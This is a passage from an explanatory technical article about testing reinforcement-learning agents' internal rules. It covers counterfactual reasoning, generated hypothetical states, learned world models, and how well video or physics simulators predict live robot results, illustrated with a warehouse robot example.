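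Ranges also tend to widen over several steps, and the problem is worse for continuous outcomes, such as how many minutes late the robot would have been. *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* (2023) found that the range for an expected outcome of this kind is uninformative without a further restriction on the causal model. A tester may also lack a full causal diagram. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, show how to work with only the partial ordering of causes that the question implies.

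### Reusing the model's error

Learned world models have the same limitation. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that training on ordinary transitions can't determine the answers to counterfactual questions, however much data or capacity the model has. If a model produces outcomes from hidden noise, relabelling that noise separately for each action changes its counterfactual answers but leaves all its ordinary predictions the same. Fitting the data better therefore can't show which labelling is right.

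The paper gets the missing information from physics. Let $\mu(s, a)$ be the model's average prediction for action $a$, and let $y$ be what actually happened. The estimate for another action $a'$ is

$$\hat{y}(a') = y + \mu(s, a') - \mu(s, a)$$

Suppose the robot's model predicts that a command will move it 2.0 metres, but an unseen slope means it moves only 1.8. If the model predicts 3.0 metres for a stronger command, subtracting the same 0.2 metres gives a corrected estimate of 2.8. This works when the disturbance's push adds to the action's and doesn't depend on it. Over a short step, the slope then reduces the distance travelled by about the same amount under either command.

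The experiments used camera images from simulators and added a hidden disturbance to each step, such as an error in a motor's target position. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explained. On a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a liquid-carrying task, the correction raised $R^2$ from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining the models. A perfect simulator that averaged over the possible disturbances reached only about 50%. When the researchers swapped the observed outcomes between events, the scores fell to between −15% and 6%, so the improvement came from information about the particular event.

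The correction fails if the disturbance changes the strength of the action. Suppose a worn motor delivers only 80% of each command. When told to drive forward 10 metres, the robot moves 8, so the model's error is −2. If told to reverse 10 metres instead, it would have moved back 8. The uncorrected model predicts 10 metres back, and adding the −2 error changes this to 12 metres back, doubling the error. In the robot hand, a fault of this type reduced the correction's $R^2$ to 6–11%, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected models.

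Collisions cause similar trouble. In a block-pushing task, even with exact average predictions, the correction gave $R^2$ values between −44% and 6% for the block's velocity, while ignoring the outcome gave 20% to 39%. The choice of coordinates also matters, because a push that adds to the robot's position doesn't simply add to pixel brightness in an image.

The warehouse robot's worst accidents don't meet these conditions because they involve oil on the floor, which weakens braking, or collisions with shelves. The correction also covers only one short step, while a delivery takes many. Ordinary logs can show that some disturbances are of the wrong type, for example if outcomes vary more after stronger commands, but they can't confirm that a disturbance is of the right type.

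### Learning from pairs of runs

A simulator can show what would have happened under a different action by running the same random events twice, once with each action. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) trained models on such pairs. Each model receives a record of what happened and an alternative action, and predicts how the record would change. It doesn't have to predict the forklift's movements if they are already in the record.

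In a simple task where an agent has to match a number, these models became easier to train than ordinary world models as the random noise grew. The task suited them because the noise was simply added to the agent's choice, so the model could calculate the noise exactly from the record. A model trained this way also learns whatever link between chance events the simulator contains. If the simulator delays the two routes independently but the real warehouse has only one forklift, the model will give 70% when the correct answer is 100%.

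Kim and colleagues also tried a method that needs no pairs. They trained an ordinary image-generating world model on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles. To replay a moment, they worked backwards from the recorded image to the noise that would have generated it, then generated a new image from that noise with a different action. The error in the obstacles was about a quarter of the ordinary model's. Policies trained with these replays hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for policies trained with ordinary rollouts. But results with ordinary rollouts varied widely across the 15 training runs, so a few bad runs may explain much of the difference.

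The obstacles in this game appear regardless of what the player does, so it is easy to check whether a replay has kept them in place. In an environment where this is harder to check, nothing in the training would guarantee that the same noise produced the same circumstances under both actions.

### When the link matters for a heuristic

A tester who wants to know a rule's average effect doesn't need the link. In all three warehouses, going straight on succeeds 10 percentage points more often than taking the detour. Buesing and colleagues prove more generally that, if the model is correct, averaging the counterfactual answers over all recorded episodes, including successes, gives the same result as ordinary rollouts. Kim and colleagues also show that their training method is correct on average with any structural causal model that has the right probabilities.

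Holding chance fixed can still reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the average. If a simulated warehouse works like the deadline one, a tester who runs both routes on the same afternoons needs only a fifth as many pairs of runs as one who draws separate afternoons for each route. Luck that affects both routes the same way cancels out. In the forklift warehouse, though, sharing the afternoons makes the estimate less precise, because luck that helps one route hurts the other.

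The staff need the link to tell whether the spill rule caused one late delivery. They also need it for some questions about many deliveries, such as how many the rule made late. If the robot took the detour on all 100 afternoons, the rule made 10 deliveries late in the deadline warehouse and prevented none from being late, so removing it would not make any delivery late. In the forklift warehouse, it made 40 late and prevented 30 from being late. Removing it there would also result in 10 more on-time deliveries overall, but replacing it with a rule based on the forklift's position would result in 40 more.

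These experiments compared whole policies or single actions, so none of them isolated a component. To blame the spill rule, a tester would also need to know that the ablation had removed that rule and nothing else.

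## Choosing which hypothetical states to test

A probe reveals a rule only if its states trigger it. The warehouse robot has a defect that appears only between 7% and 10% charge: it drives through a spill even though it has enough charge to go around. If a tester picks charge levels at random and puts a spill on the route in one state out of 20, about one state in 670 will show the defect. A tester who runs 500 such states would miss it almost half the time.

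Testers therefore usually have to choose their states. A useful state is possible under the rules of the environment, reachable from the agent's present situation, and informative, meaning that competing explanations of the agent's behaviour predict different responses to it. Testers would learn little about how the robot's two rules conflict from a spill at 60% charge, because the charger rule has zero strength at that charge.

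A state can look plausible and still be unreachable. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) give the example of an algorithm that had to find a chess position in which a particular move would be best. The position it found closely resembles the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. Checking reachability exactly can require searching every possible transition, which takes far too much computation in a large environment. Checking whether the agent visits similar states when it runs takes less computation, but it wrongly rejects states that the agent would visit only if it had a different goal. It would also reject many states that a single component would reach if it alone controlled the agent.

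Reachability matters when the tester wants to know whether the robot will have an accident, but much less when the tester only wants to know what the spill rule reacts to.

### Editing a state by hand

The simplest method is to hypothesize which feature of the state the agent responds to, change only that feature, and check whether the agent's response changes as predicted.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this method to check explanations based on saliency maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that relied on such maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

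Atrey and colleagues trained agents on two Atari games, using versions whose underlying state can be edited directly. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at gaps in the wall. A saliency map does highlight the gap. If the agent were looking for gaps, the highlight should follow the gap when it moves. But it faded when they moved the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern.

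This weakens the evidence for an aiming rule but doesn't show that the agent lacks one, because Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency maps in this test, not where the agent sent the ball.

In their second game, Amidar, the agent has to cover a maze while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the on-screen score as brightly as the agent itself. They tried freezing the displayed score, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every few steps and replacing it with random numbers. Each edit changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The saliency maps hardly changed, so they were almost no help in predicting which edits would do the most harm.

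The agent's play depended on the score, which should have been irrelevant. Ordinary play would probably never have revealed this, because the score always goes up in the usual way. The edited states were useful even though they could never occur in a normal game.

Atrey and colleagues also tested whether enemies become more salient as they get closer to the player. They found no meaningful link between distance and salience, either in 1,000 recorded frames or when they moved the enemies. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. The maps are still a reasonable way to decide which edits to try.

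An edit can easily change more than the tester intended. For example, a tester who wants to know whether the spill rule depends on distance might move the robot closer to the spill. If this also moves the robot closer to the charger, either distance could explain a change in behaviour. Moving the spill instead keeps the robot's distance to the charger fixed. Repeated edits also work poorly on agents with memory, which can carry traces of one edit into the next test. The biggest limitation is that this method can only test hypotheses someone has already thought of.

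### Generating the nearest state that changes the decision

A tester can instead ask what would have to be different for the agent to act differently. Given a state $s$ and another action $a'$, the task is to find the most similar state in which the policy would choose $a'$:

$$s' = \arg\min_{x}\ d(s, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(x) = a'$$

Here $d$ measures how much two states differ. At 8% charge, the robot drives through the spill. The nearest state in which it takes the detour is probably the same scene with slightly more than 10% charge, which shows the tester where the policy switches from one rule to the other. The tester still needs a rollout to show that the policy switches to the charger rule too early, since the robot could complete the detour with as little as 7% charge.

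To probe a single component, the tester could put the condition on that component's activity instead of on the action, for example by searching for the nearest state in which the spill rule fires. The experiments below all used the whole policy's action.

Finding such a state is hard when the policy sees images, because most changes to an image produce noise. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained one network to compress each game image into a short code and another to rebuild the image from that code and the agent's action probabilities. Training removes information about the agent's action from the code, so the second network has to get it from the probabilities. Changing the probabilities then changes the rebuilt image.

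A user study tested whether these images help people find a hidden flaw. Sixty people who weren't machine learning experts studied two agents that played Space Invaders about equally well. One agent couldn't see its own ship, but people couldn't tell which one by watching them play. Half the participants saw generated images. The others saw real frames, taken from 25 million steps of play, in which the agent was in a similar situation but acted differently. People identified the flawed agent more effectively with the generated images than with the real frames or no explanation.

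Hypothetical states succeeded here where watching live runs had failed. Real frames always showed possible states, but the closest one was sometimes very different from the original. Generated images stayed close to the original but could show impossible states. For example, the generator once drew two player-controlled submarines in Seaquest, a game that has only one, although none of its training images had contained more than one.

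Checking whether the policy would take the new action can't detect that kind of mistake. Olson and colleagues note that a policy can give an action a high probability in an image that any person would recognise as fake. It can do the same after a change too small for a person to see. In both cases the state satisfies the formula but provides little evidence of how the agent behaves in the game.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, criticised the earlier method because it trained the generator only indirectly to change the agent's action. They adapted a technique for translating images between categories, such as horses and zebras. In their version, each category is the set of states in which the agent chooses a particular action, so translating a "left" state into a "right" state should alter only what matters to that choice. Training rewards realistic images and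 images that a classifier assigns to the desired action, and it penalises unnecessary changes. The classifier only approximates the agent, so a tester still has to run the real policy on each generated state.

In one example, an agent playing the Atari game Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to find the path. In a generated state without the ghost, the agent takes the shortest path, which supports the explanation that it was avoiding the ghost.

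Huber and colleagues gave the people in their user study a harder task than finding an object that an agent ignores. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards, so that one hunted ghosts, one collected power pills and one just tried to stay alive. Their images helped people work out these strategies better than Olson's did, but didn't help them decide which agent to trust with a particular job.

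### Predicting what the agent expected

The methods so far search for a state in which the policy would choose another action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from an action and the state that followed it. A user names the action they wanted. An ordinary world model predicts the state that action would have led to, and from this the reverse model predicts a state in which the agent might have taken the action. Both models learn from the same recordings, with the order of events reversed for the reverse model.

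Seventy people watched agents fail to make coffee in a game after someone had moved, removed or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and one group also saw what the reverse model predicted the agent had expected at each snapshot. Participants chose the cause of the failure from 16 combinations of an object and a change. Those who saw the predictions were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others. When the change was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, the rates were 27% and 3%.

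The reason this works is easiest to see from Bayes' rule. If the recordings come from the policy $\pi$ itself, then

$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\Pr(s_t)$$

The middle term gives more weight to states in which the policy tends to choose the action, so the reverse model reflects the agent's behaviour without needing to run the policy. But the reverse model may be wrong for states outside the recordings, and some recordings come from earlier versions of the policy. Singh and colleagues don't report running the finished policy on the generated states to check whether it takes the desired action.

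They had also deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so that it would fail if anything in the kitchen was different. The reverse model had therefore seen only that kitchen, and it could reveal that an object was missing by putting the object back in its usual place. A model trained in many different kitchens might not do this. The study is good evidence that such pictures help people, but weaker evidence that the method finds the conditions under which a more adaptable agent would act differently.

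### Synthesising states that maximise a quantity

A tester who doesn't have a particular decision in mind can look for states that score highest on some measure of interest. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2020), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a model $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image of the environment. They then adjusted those numbers to maximise a target function $J$:

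$$z^* = \arg\max_z\ J\big(G(z)\big)$$

The target could be the agent's preference for a certain action, or a sign that it expected a very good or very bad outcome. The method was used on Atari games and a driving simulator.

Choosing the target is the difficult part. Maximising the strength of the robot's charger rule leads to a state with an empty battery, from which the tester learns very little. It is better to minimise the difference between the strengths of the two rules while both are firing. This leads to states near 10% charge, where both strengths are about 90, and a few more tests on either side of that charge would uncover the defect.

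Siddharth Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to sequences of states in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020). Their method, ReQueST, learns what a user wants before the agent does anything dangerous. It creates hypothetical behaviour using a generative model of starting states and a learned world model, asks the user to score it, and trains a network to predict the scores.

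ReQueST looks for behaviour for which the predicted score is very high or very low, for which several copies of the score network disagree, or which differs from anything the user has already scored. Behaviour with a high predicted score is useful because the user may strongly dislike it, which exposes a mistake in the network. The search balances this interest against realism:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \big[J(\tau) + \lambda \log \hat{p}(\tau)\big]$$

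Here $\tau$ is a hypothetical sequence, and $\hat{p}(\tau)$ is its probability according to the learned models. A large $\lambda$ keeps the search close to familiar behaviour, while a small $\lambda$ allows stranger and possibly more informative examples. The same tradeoff applies when testing any rule, because requiring strict realism excludes nonsense such as a second submarine but can also exclude the rare combination of low battery and spilled oil.

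ReQueST tests a model of the user's wishes, so its experiments don't show how well the approach would expose rules inside a policy. The experiments used simulated users, a simple navigation task and a car-racing game.

### Scoring states by imagined episodes

Some failures appear only after many steps, so testers may not be able to tell from a starting state alone whether it is worth testing. Running every candidate in a good simulator would show which ones fail, but each run can take tens of seconds. Testers have therefore trained faster models, called surrogates, to predict the failures.

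*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach for learned agents to Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, who in 2018 trained a failure predictor on an agent's training history and used it to choose which situations to test. A later system, INDAGO, uses a similar predictor to search for the starting conditions most likely to make the agent fail. Both predict the outcome from the starting conditions, such as the layout of a car park, without using what happened during each recorded episode.

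DreamTest, built by Xu and colleagues, trains a world model on those records and uses it to predict how an episode would unfold from untested conditions. The model uses the same kind of memory and random sampling as Dreamer, but Xu and colleagues changed it so that its memory starts from a description of the conditions and it receives that description again at every step. For example, the model still has the road layout when the simulated car reaches a bend.

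At each step $t$ of an imagined episode, the model predicts the next observation, the reward and the agent's next action. It also predicts the probability $\hat{d}_t$ that the episode ends at that step, and the probability $\hat{y}_t$ that it is a failure if it does. The score for one imagined episode is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t}\left[\prod_{i<t}(1-\hat{d}_i)\right]\hat{d}_t\,\hat{y}_t$$

The product is the probability that the episode has lasted until step $t$. Suppose the robot's trip has a 10% chance of ending at the first step, where the failure prediction is 0.9. If it continues, it has a 50% chance of ending at the second step, where the prediction is 0.8. Otherwise it ends at the third, where the prediction is 0.2. The predictions are weighted by the probabilities of ending at each step, which are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.54. DreamTest averages the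 scores of many imagined episodes and gives the highest-scoring conditions to the simulator.

Xu and colleagues tested it on three agents:

- In Parking, a car has to reach a parking space without hitting other vehicles.
- In Humanoid, a simulated body has to stay upright for 300 steps.
- In DonkeyCar, a car has to stay on a winding road using camera images.

Each method could propose 50 starting conditions, which the researchers ran in the simulator. They counted a failure as new if its starting conditions, rounded to four decimal places, didn't match those of a failure already recorded. Earlier evaluations had also counted repeats.

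Using an average of ten trained models, DreamTest found 14.5 new failures per run on Parking, while the best rival found 11.2. The figures were 21.5 and 17.6 on Humanoid, and 12.2 and 6.8 on DonkeyCar. The Humanoid difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Random testing found less than one new failure on Parking and DonkeyCar and at most four on Humanoid, so the rivals also did much better than random testing.

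To test whether imagining the episode was responsible, Xu and colleagues shortened or removed the imagined episode. They measured how well each version ranked failures above successes. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores close to the failure rate, which was 0.026 on Parking, 0.070 on Humanoid and 0.115 on DonkeyCar.

| What the model imagines | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
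| Full episode | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Half the maximum length | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| One step | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| Nothing (direct prediction from the same trained model) | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |

Imagining the full episode more than doubled the score on DonkeyCar and helped on Parking. On Humanoid it made almost no difference, probably because the body's initial posture largely determines whether it will fall. Stopping after one step was little better than random in two of the three tasks.

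On these tasks, a rough prediction of the whole episode was more useful to DreamTest than an accurate prediction of its beginning. This seems to conflict with the advice to keep rollouts short, since the model's errors did build up. After 30 steps, its predictions for Humanoid and DonkeyCar were only slightly closer to the real states than the average training episode was. But DreamTest can work with inexact states as long as episodes that will fail look worse than episodes that will succeed.

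The method is also fairly fast after training. Training one model takes 20 minutes to an hour, and training all ten takes ten times as much computation. Ranking 3,000 candidates then takes about 30 seconds. Searches that repeatedly modify known failures can be much slower. One such search took 30 to 40 hours on DonkeyCar, mainly because it kept failing to construct valid roads.

### A search that found the same crashes

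Another search on DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm, mostly repeated known failures. It starts from recorded failures, makes random changes and keeps the highest-scoring candidates. With DreamTest's scores, it produced an average of 36.8 failures from 50 proposals, but 33 of those were exact copies of known failures. Ranking freshly generated roads produced fewer failures in total but more new ones, 12.2 compared with 3.8.

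Xu and colleagues suggest that the search stayed near known crashes because DreamTest was accurate enough to identify the dangerous region around each one. Less accurate models gave noisier scores, which may have helped the search reach new regions. A tester looking for unsuspected rules should therefore reward states for being different from those already found, as well as for being dangerous.

Counting new conditions doesn't fully solve this, because a tiny change to a road can produce essentially the same crash. Xu and colleagues also grouped failures by how the episode unfolded. DreamTest usually covered more groups than the competing methods, though not with the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar.

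Old records can also mislead a search, because an agent may have since learned to handle a situation it once failed in. When the researchers reran recorded conditions with the finished agents, about 2% of outcomes changed on Parking, 8% on Humanoid and 10% on DonkeyCar. On Parking, most changes were from failure to success, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

### Why the failures don't identify a component

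DreamTest learns a copy of the agent's behaviour from the records and uses it, instead of the agent's own policy, to select actions in imagined episodes. The copy accounted for 82% of the variation in the real agent's actions on Parking, 79% on Humanoid and 64% on DonkeyCar.

Even a copy that behaves exactly like the agent may not contain the same rules, because networks with different components can behave in the same way. A tester who wants to know whether the spill rule caused an imagined crash can't ablate that rule in the copy, because the copy doesn't have it.

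Xu and colleagues propose using the real policy in future versions. The tester could then repeat an imagined episode with one component switched off, if the world model produces observations in the policy's input format. Until then, the tester can use DreamTest to decide where to look, but has to run the real network to identify the cause.

All the reported failures were confirmed in the simulators the agents were trained for, which count as the target environments in these tests. The results don't show whether a physical car would leave the road in the same places.

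### How a search selects the model's errors

A search for states with the highest predicted risk favours both dangerous states and states whose danger the model overestimates. Overestimation matters more as the search gets larger. Suppose every candidate has the same true failure rate of 10%, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 18% among 10 candidates, 26% among 1,000, and 34% among a million.

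Real errors are less evenly spread, which can make the problem worse. Hansen and Wang found that they tend to be largest in rare states, and a search for unusual failures is likely to visit those states. A search through images can also exploit the policy's sensitivity to meaningless details and find a state in which the spill rule fires because of a pixel pattern that no camera would produce.

When DreamTest ranked new roads on DonkeyCar, about three quarters of its 50 proposals turned out not to be new failures. On Humanoid, the share was more than half. Some false alarms are inevitable when failures are rare, so these figures don't show how many the search caused. But averaging ten models raised the number of new failures found from 7.7 to 12.2 on DonkeyCar and from 12.7 to 21.5 on Humanoid, which would be expected if the search could exploit each model's own errors and averaging reduced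 them.

Checking each failure in a better simulator or a live trial removes these false alarms, but it can't find failures that the search never proposed. If the warehouse model treats wet floors as dry, it will give every trip through a spill a low risk score, so the tester will never check one. Some of the budget for these checks should therefore go to states that the model scores as low-risk.

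If the search proposes a state with a spill and 8% charge, the tester can run the robot's real policy from that state in the best available simulator and see whether the robot skids. If it does, the tester can run the policy again with the charger rule ablated. If the robot then takes the detour and arrives safely, that would be much better evidence against the rule than the imagined skid that led the tester to the state.

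## How well simulated results predict live ones

A live trial is the final check on a simulated result, but live trials are a slow way to show that failures are rare. Suppose the warehouse robot makes $n$ independent deliveries without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

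$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 deliveries without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 deliveries without a failure, or 104 days of nonstop operation at five minutes per delivery. If the robot fails once, the total needed rises to about 47,000. Most robotics studies run far fewer trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) gives 20 to 40 live trials as typical, and even 40 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 7%.

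Staging the dangerous situation greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose a low battery and a spill coincide on 1 trip in 1,000. The staff can then show that this combination causes a failure on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000 by showing that the robot fails in fewer than a tenth of such cases, which takes about 30 staged runs without a failure. But they need to know how often the combination occurs, and they learn nothing from the staged runs about dangers they didn't think to stage.

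A simulator makes 30,000 runs practical, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated warehouse. A million runs without a failure would put the simulated rate below about 3 in a million, but the real robot could still skid on every spill. The value of the simulated runs therefore depends on how closely their results match live ones. The robot studies that have measured this compare whole policies, so they provide only indirect evidence about components.

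### Two measures of agreement

Researchers usually run several policies both live and in simulation, then compare the success rates. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated one. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points $(R_i, S_i)$ are to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

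Here $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

The other common measure is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which captures how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

For each policy, this metric takes the largest difference in real success between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all $N$ policies. Zero is the best possible score, and swapping two policies with nearly equal real success raises the score very little.

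Suppose three versions of the warehouse robot complete 70%, 50% and 45% of real trips, and the simulator predicts 60%, 35% and 40%. The simulator ranks the second and third versions in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or 0.033. The correlation is still 0.93, even though the predictions are 10 points too low on average. Neither measure penalises a simulator that is wrong by the same amount for every policy, so neither shows whether the predicted success rates are accurate.

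### Robot policies in generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested policies for a two-armed robot inside a fine-tuned version of Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator. The fine-tuned generator takes the current images from the robot's four cameras and a series of planned arm positions, and produces the images that would follow. The policy chooses its next movements from those images, so it responds to simulated states, as a test of a heuristic requires.

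Researchers compared eight versions of a learned policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. Over the whole study, the researchers checked the simulated results against more than 1,600 live trials. In familiar conditions, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and simulated success rates rose almost linearly with real ones, though they were lower.

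The researchers created unfamiliar conditions by editing the photograph of a scene with an image generator. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up, then built the same scenes on a real table. For the policy that had done best in familiar conditions, the simulator predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new object most. Live results were consistent with this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. Those figures compare kinds of change for a single policy. When the researchers compared five versions of the policy under each change, agreement was strongest for the cloth and the toys. All five did badly with new objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

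The generated videos also suggested that the best policy has an internal rule of reaching for familiar objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana instead, and a significant share of its failures with new objects followed this pattern. The rule is plausible, but it remains a guess based on the behaviour of the whole policy, because nobody looked for a component that implements it.

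The same team searched for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes in which a robot could carry out an ordinary instruction safely or dangerously. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to hurry and grab a red block, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. This is good evidence that failures found in simulation can also happen on a real robot, but a few confirmed examples don't show how many simulated failures wouldn't happen in reality or how many real dangers the simulator would miss.

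In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a much higher correlation, 0.989. They trained a video model on recordings of one type of robot arm and used it to test eight policies that already had scores on RoboArena, a benchmark of live trials with the same type of arm. Each rollout started from the first images of a RoboArena episode and ran for 30 seconds, with the policy again responding to generated images. GPT-4o scored the 4,186 resulting videos from 0 to 5.

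Graded scoring of the videos accounts for part of the high correlation, which fell to 0.901 when only complete successes counted. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.944 for the graded score and 0.876 for complete successes. Because there were only eight policies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.901 runs from about 0.54 to 0.98, using Fisher's approximation.

The graded score gives partial credit when the video model breaks down. If the object vanishes just as the gripper touches it, the rollout scores 3, because the policy had done well up to that point. This is sensible for ranking policies, since it doesn't penalize a policy for the model's mistake. It is less useful to a tester who wants to know whether the warehouse robot skids, because a rollout can earn credit for the approach without showing what happens next.

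Jeon and colleagues also edited their starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. The scores in these scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's ordinary live trials, so the simulated ranking hardly changed with the scenery. Nobody ran the robots in a real mine, however, and the ranking there could be different.

### When the actions are fixed in advance

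Another recent result looks just as strong but comes from a narrower test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) compared six RoboArena policies on the same 90 sessions, for 540 evaluations in total. GPT-5 judged whether each generated video showed a success. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983, with an MMRV of only 0.002.

Their model receives the first image of a session and the policy's actions for the whole session. The policy never sees the generated images, so they can't affect its actions. The test can show whether the model predicts the consequences of given actions, but not whether the policy would have chosen those actions in the simulated scene. If the model drew puddles too faintly to trigger the warehouse robot's spill rule, this test wouldn't reveal the problem.

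Predicting consequences is still the harder part of testing a heuristic. Most robot recordings show successes, and Tu and colleagues found that existing video models did consistently worse on failed runs than on successful ones. To address this weakness in training their model, they altered actions from successful recordings, for example by changing the arm's position or when the gripper closed. No recording showed what the altered actions would have led to, so they rewarded the model for generating videos that followed the actions and looked physically possible, whether or not the task succeeded.

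Training a policy inside a video model provides less direct evidence. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *WoVR+* and then ran the trained policies on real robots. Average success over six tasks was 16.7% higher than after ordinary training on demonstrations, and success on a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30% to 75%. Training in a model that got most consequences wrong would probably not have produced these gains.

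However, the researchers had to work hard to keep the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes. They divided the long task into stages and started imagined rollouts from recorded states at the beginning of each stage, so no rollout had to cover the whole task. They also smoothed the random variations in the policy's movements, because jerky movements made the predictions worse. When they tested long rollouts, every video model's predictions got worse over 200 frames, as the theory of compounding errors suggests.

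### A physics engine as the alternative

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, are more sceptical of video models. In their experiments, openly available ones struggled to model physical contact reliably, and therefore to estimate how well policies perform. Their own system builds a three-dimensional copy of a room from a few minutes of video and uses a physics engine to calculate how objects move. Its results had an average correlation of 0.9 with live results in paired tests, and a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena scores.

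The disagreement may be partly due to differences between the video models tested. Jeon and colleagues also started from an openly available model, but they trained it further on robot recordings and taught it to handle errors in its own predictions. A good or bad result for one video model therefore doesn't establish how well another will perform, so a tester has to check the particular model on tasks like the ones that matter.

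In PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues found that briefly fine-tuning a policy on simulated demonstrations made its simulated results match its live ones much better. They aimed to get the policy used to how the simulator looks, without teaching it new tasks. But fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so the policy in the simulator is no longer exactly the one that runs on the robot. A tester who ablates a component in the fine-tuned copy would have to check that the component does the same job in the original.

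### What a high correlation leaves open

All these correlations compare average success across a handful of policies or conditions. A test of a heuristic measures one component's effect, often in a single state. A simulator could predict average success well and still be nearly useless for measuring that effect.

A simulator can predict the average success rate correctly and still be wrong about individual cases. Suppose the robot fails in 20 of 100 starting states, and the simulator also predicts 20 failures, but in 20 other states. The success rates match, yet the simulator is wrong about 40 of the 100 states. A tester who wanted to know what happens at 8% charge with a spill ahead could get the wrong answer from a simulator that gets every average right.

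Correlations also depend on how much the policies differ. If a simulator's errors are independent of the true success rates, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + e^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true success rates and $e$ is the spread of the errors. Take errors of 5 percentage points. For a group of policies whose success rates have a spread of 20 points, the correlation is 0.97. For a group with a spread of 3 points, it is 0.51, although the simulator is exactly as accurate as before. Leaderboards mix strong and weak policies, which favours high correlations. Ablating one rule among many may change success by only a few points. Some of the simulator's errors will cancel when a tester compares the same policy with and without the rule, but nobody can read off from a leaderboard correlation how many.

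A component in control may also act in ways that none of the tested policies would. Zhou and colleagues give some idea of how much less accurate predictions become for unusual actions. They sampled exploratory actions from a policy, ran them in a conventional simulator, and compared the outcomes with their video model's predictions. For the robot's head camera, the visual error (lower is better) was 0.206, compared with 0.148 for recorded demonstrations. The two tests used different sequences, so the comparison is rough. The exploratory actions were also much closer to normal behaviour than those of a rule in sole control might be.

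### Which errors caused the difference

When a policy does worse live than in simulation, the tester will usually find many differences between the two runs, most of them harmless. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, developed a way to find the harmful ones.

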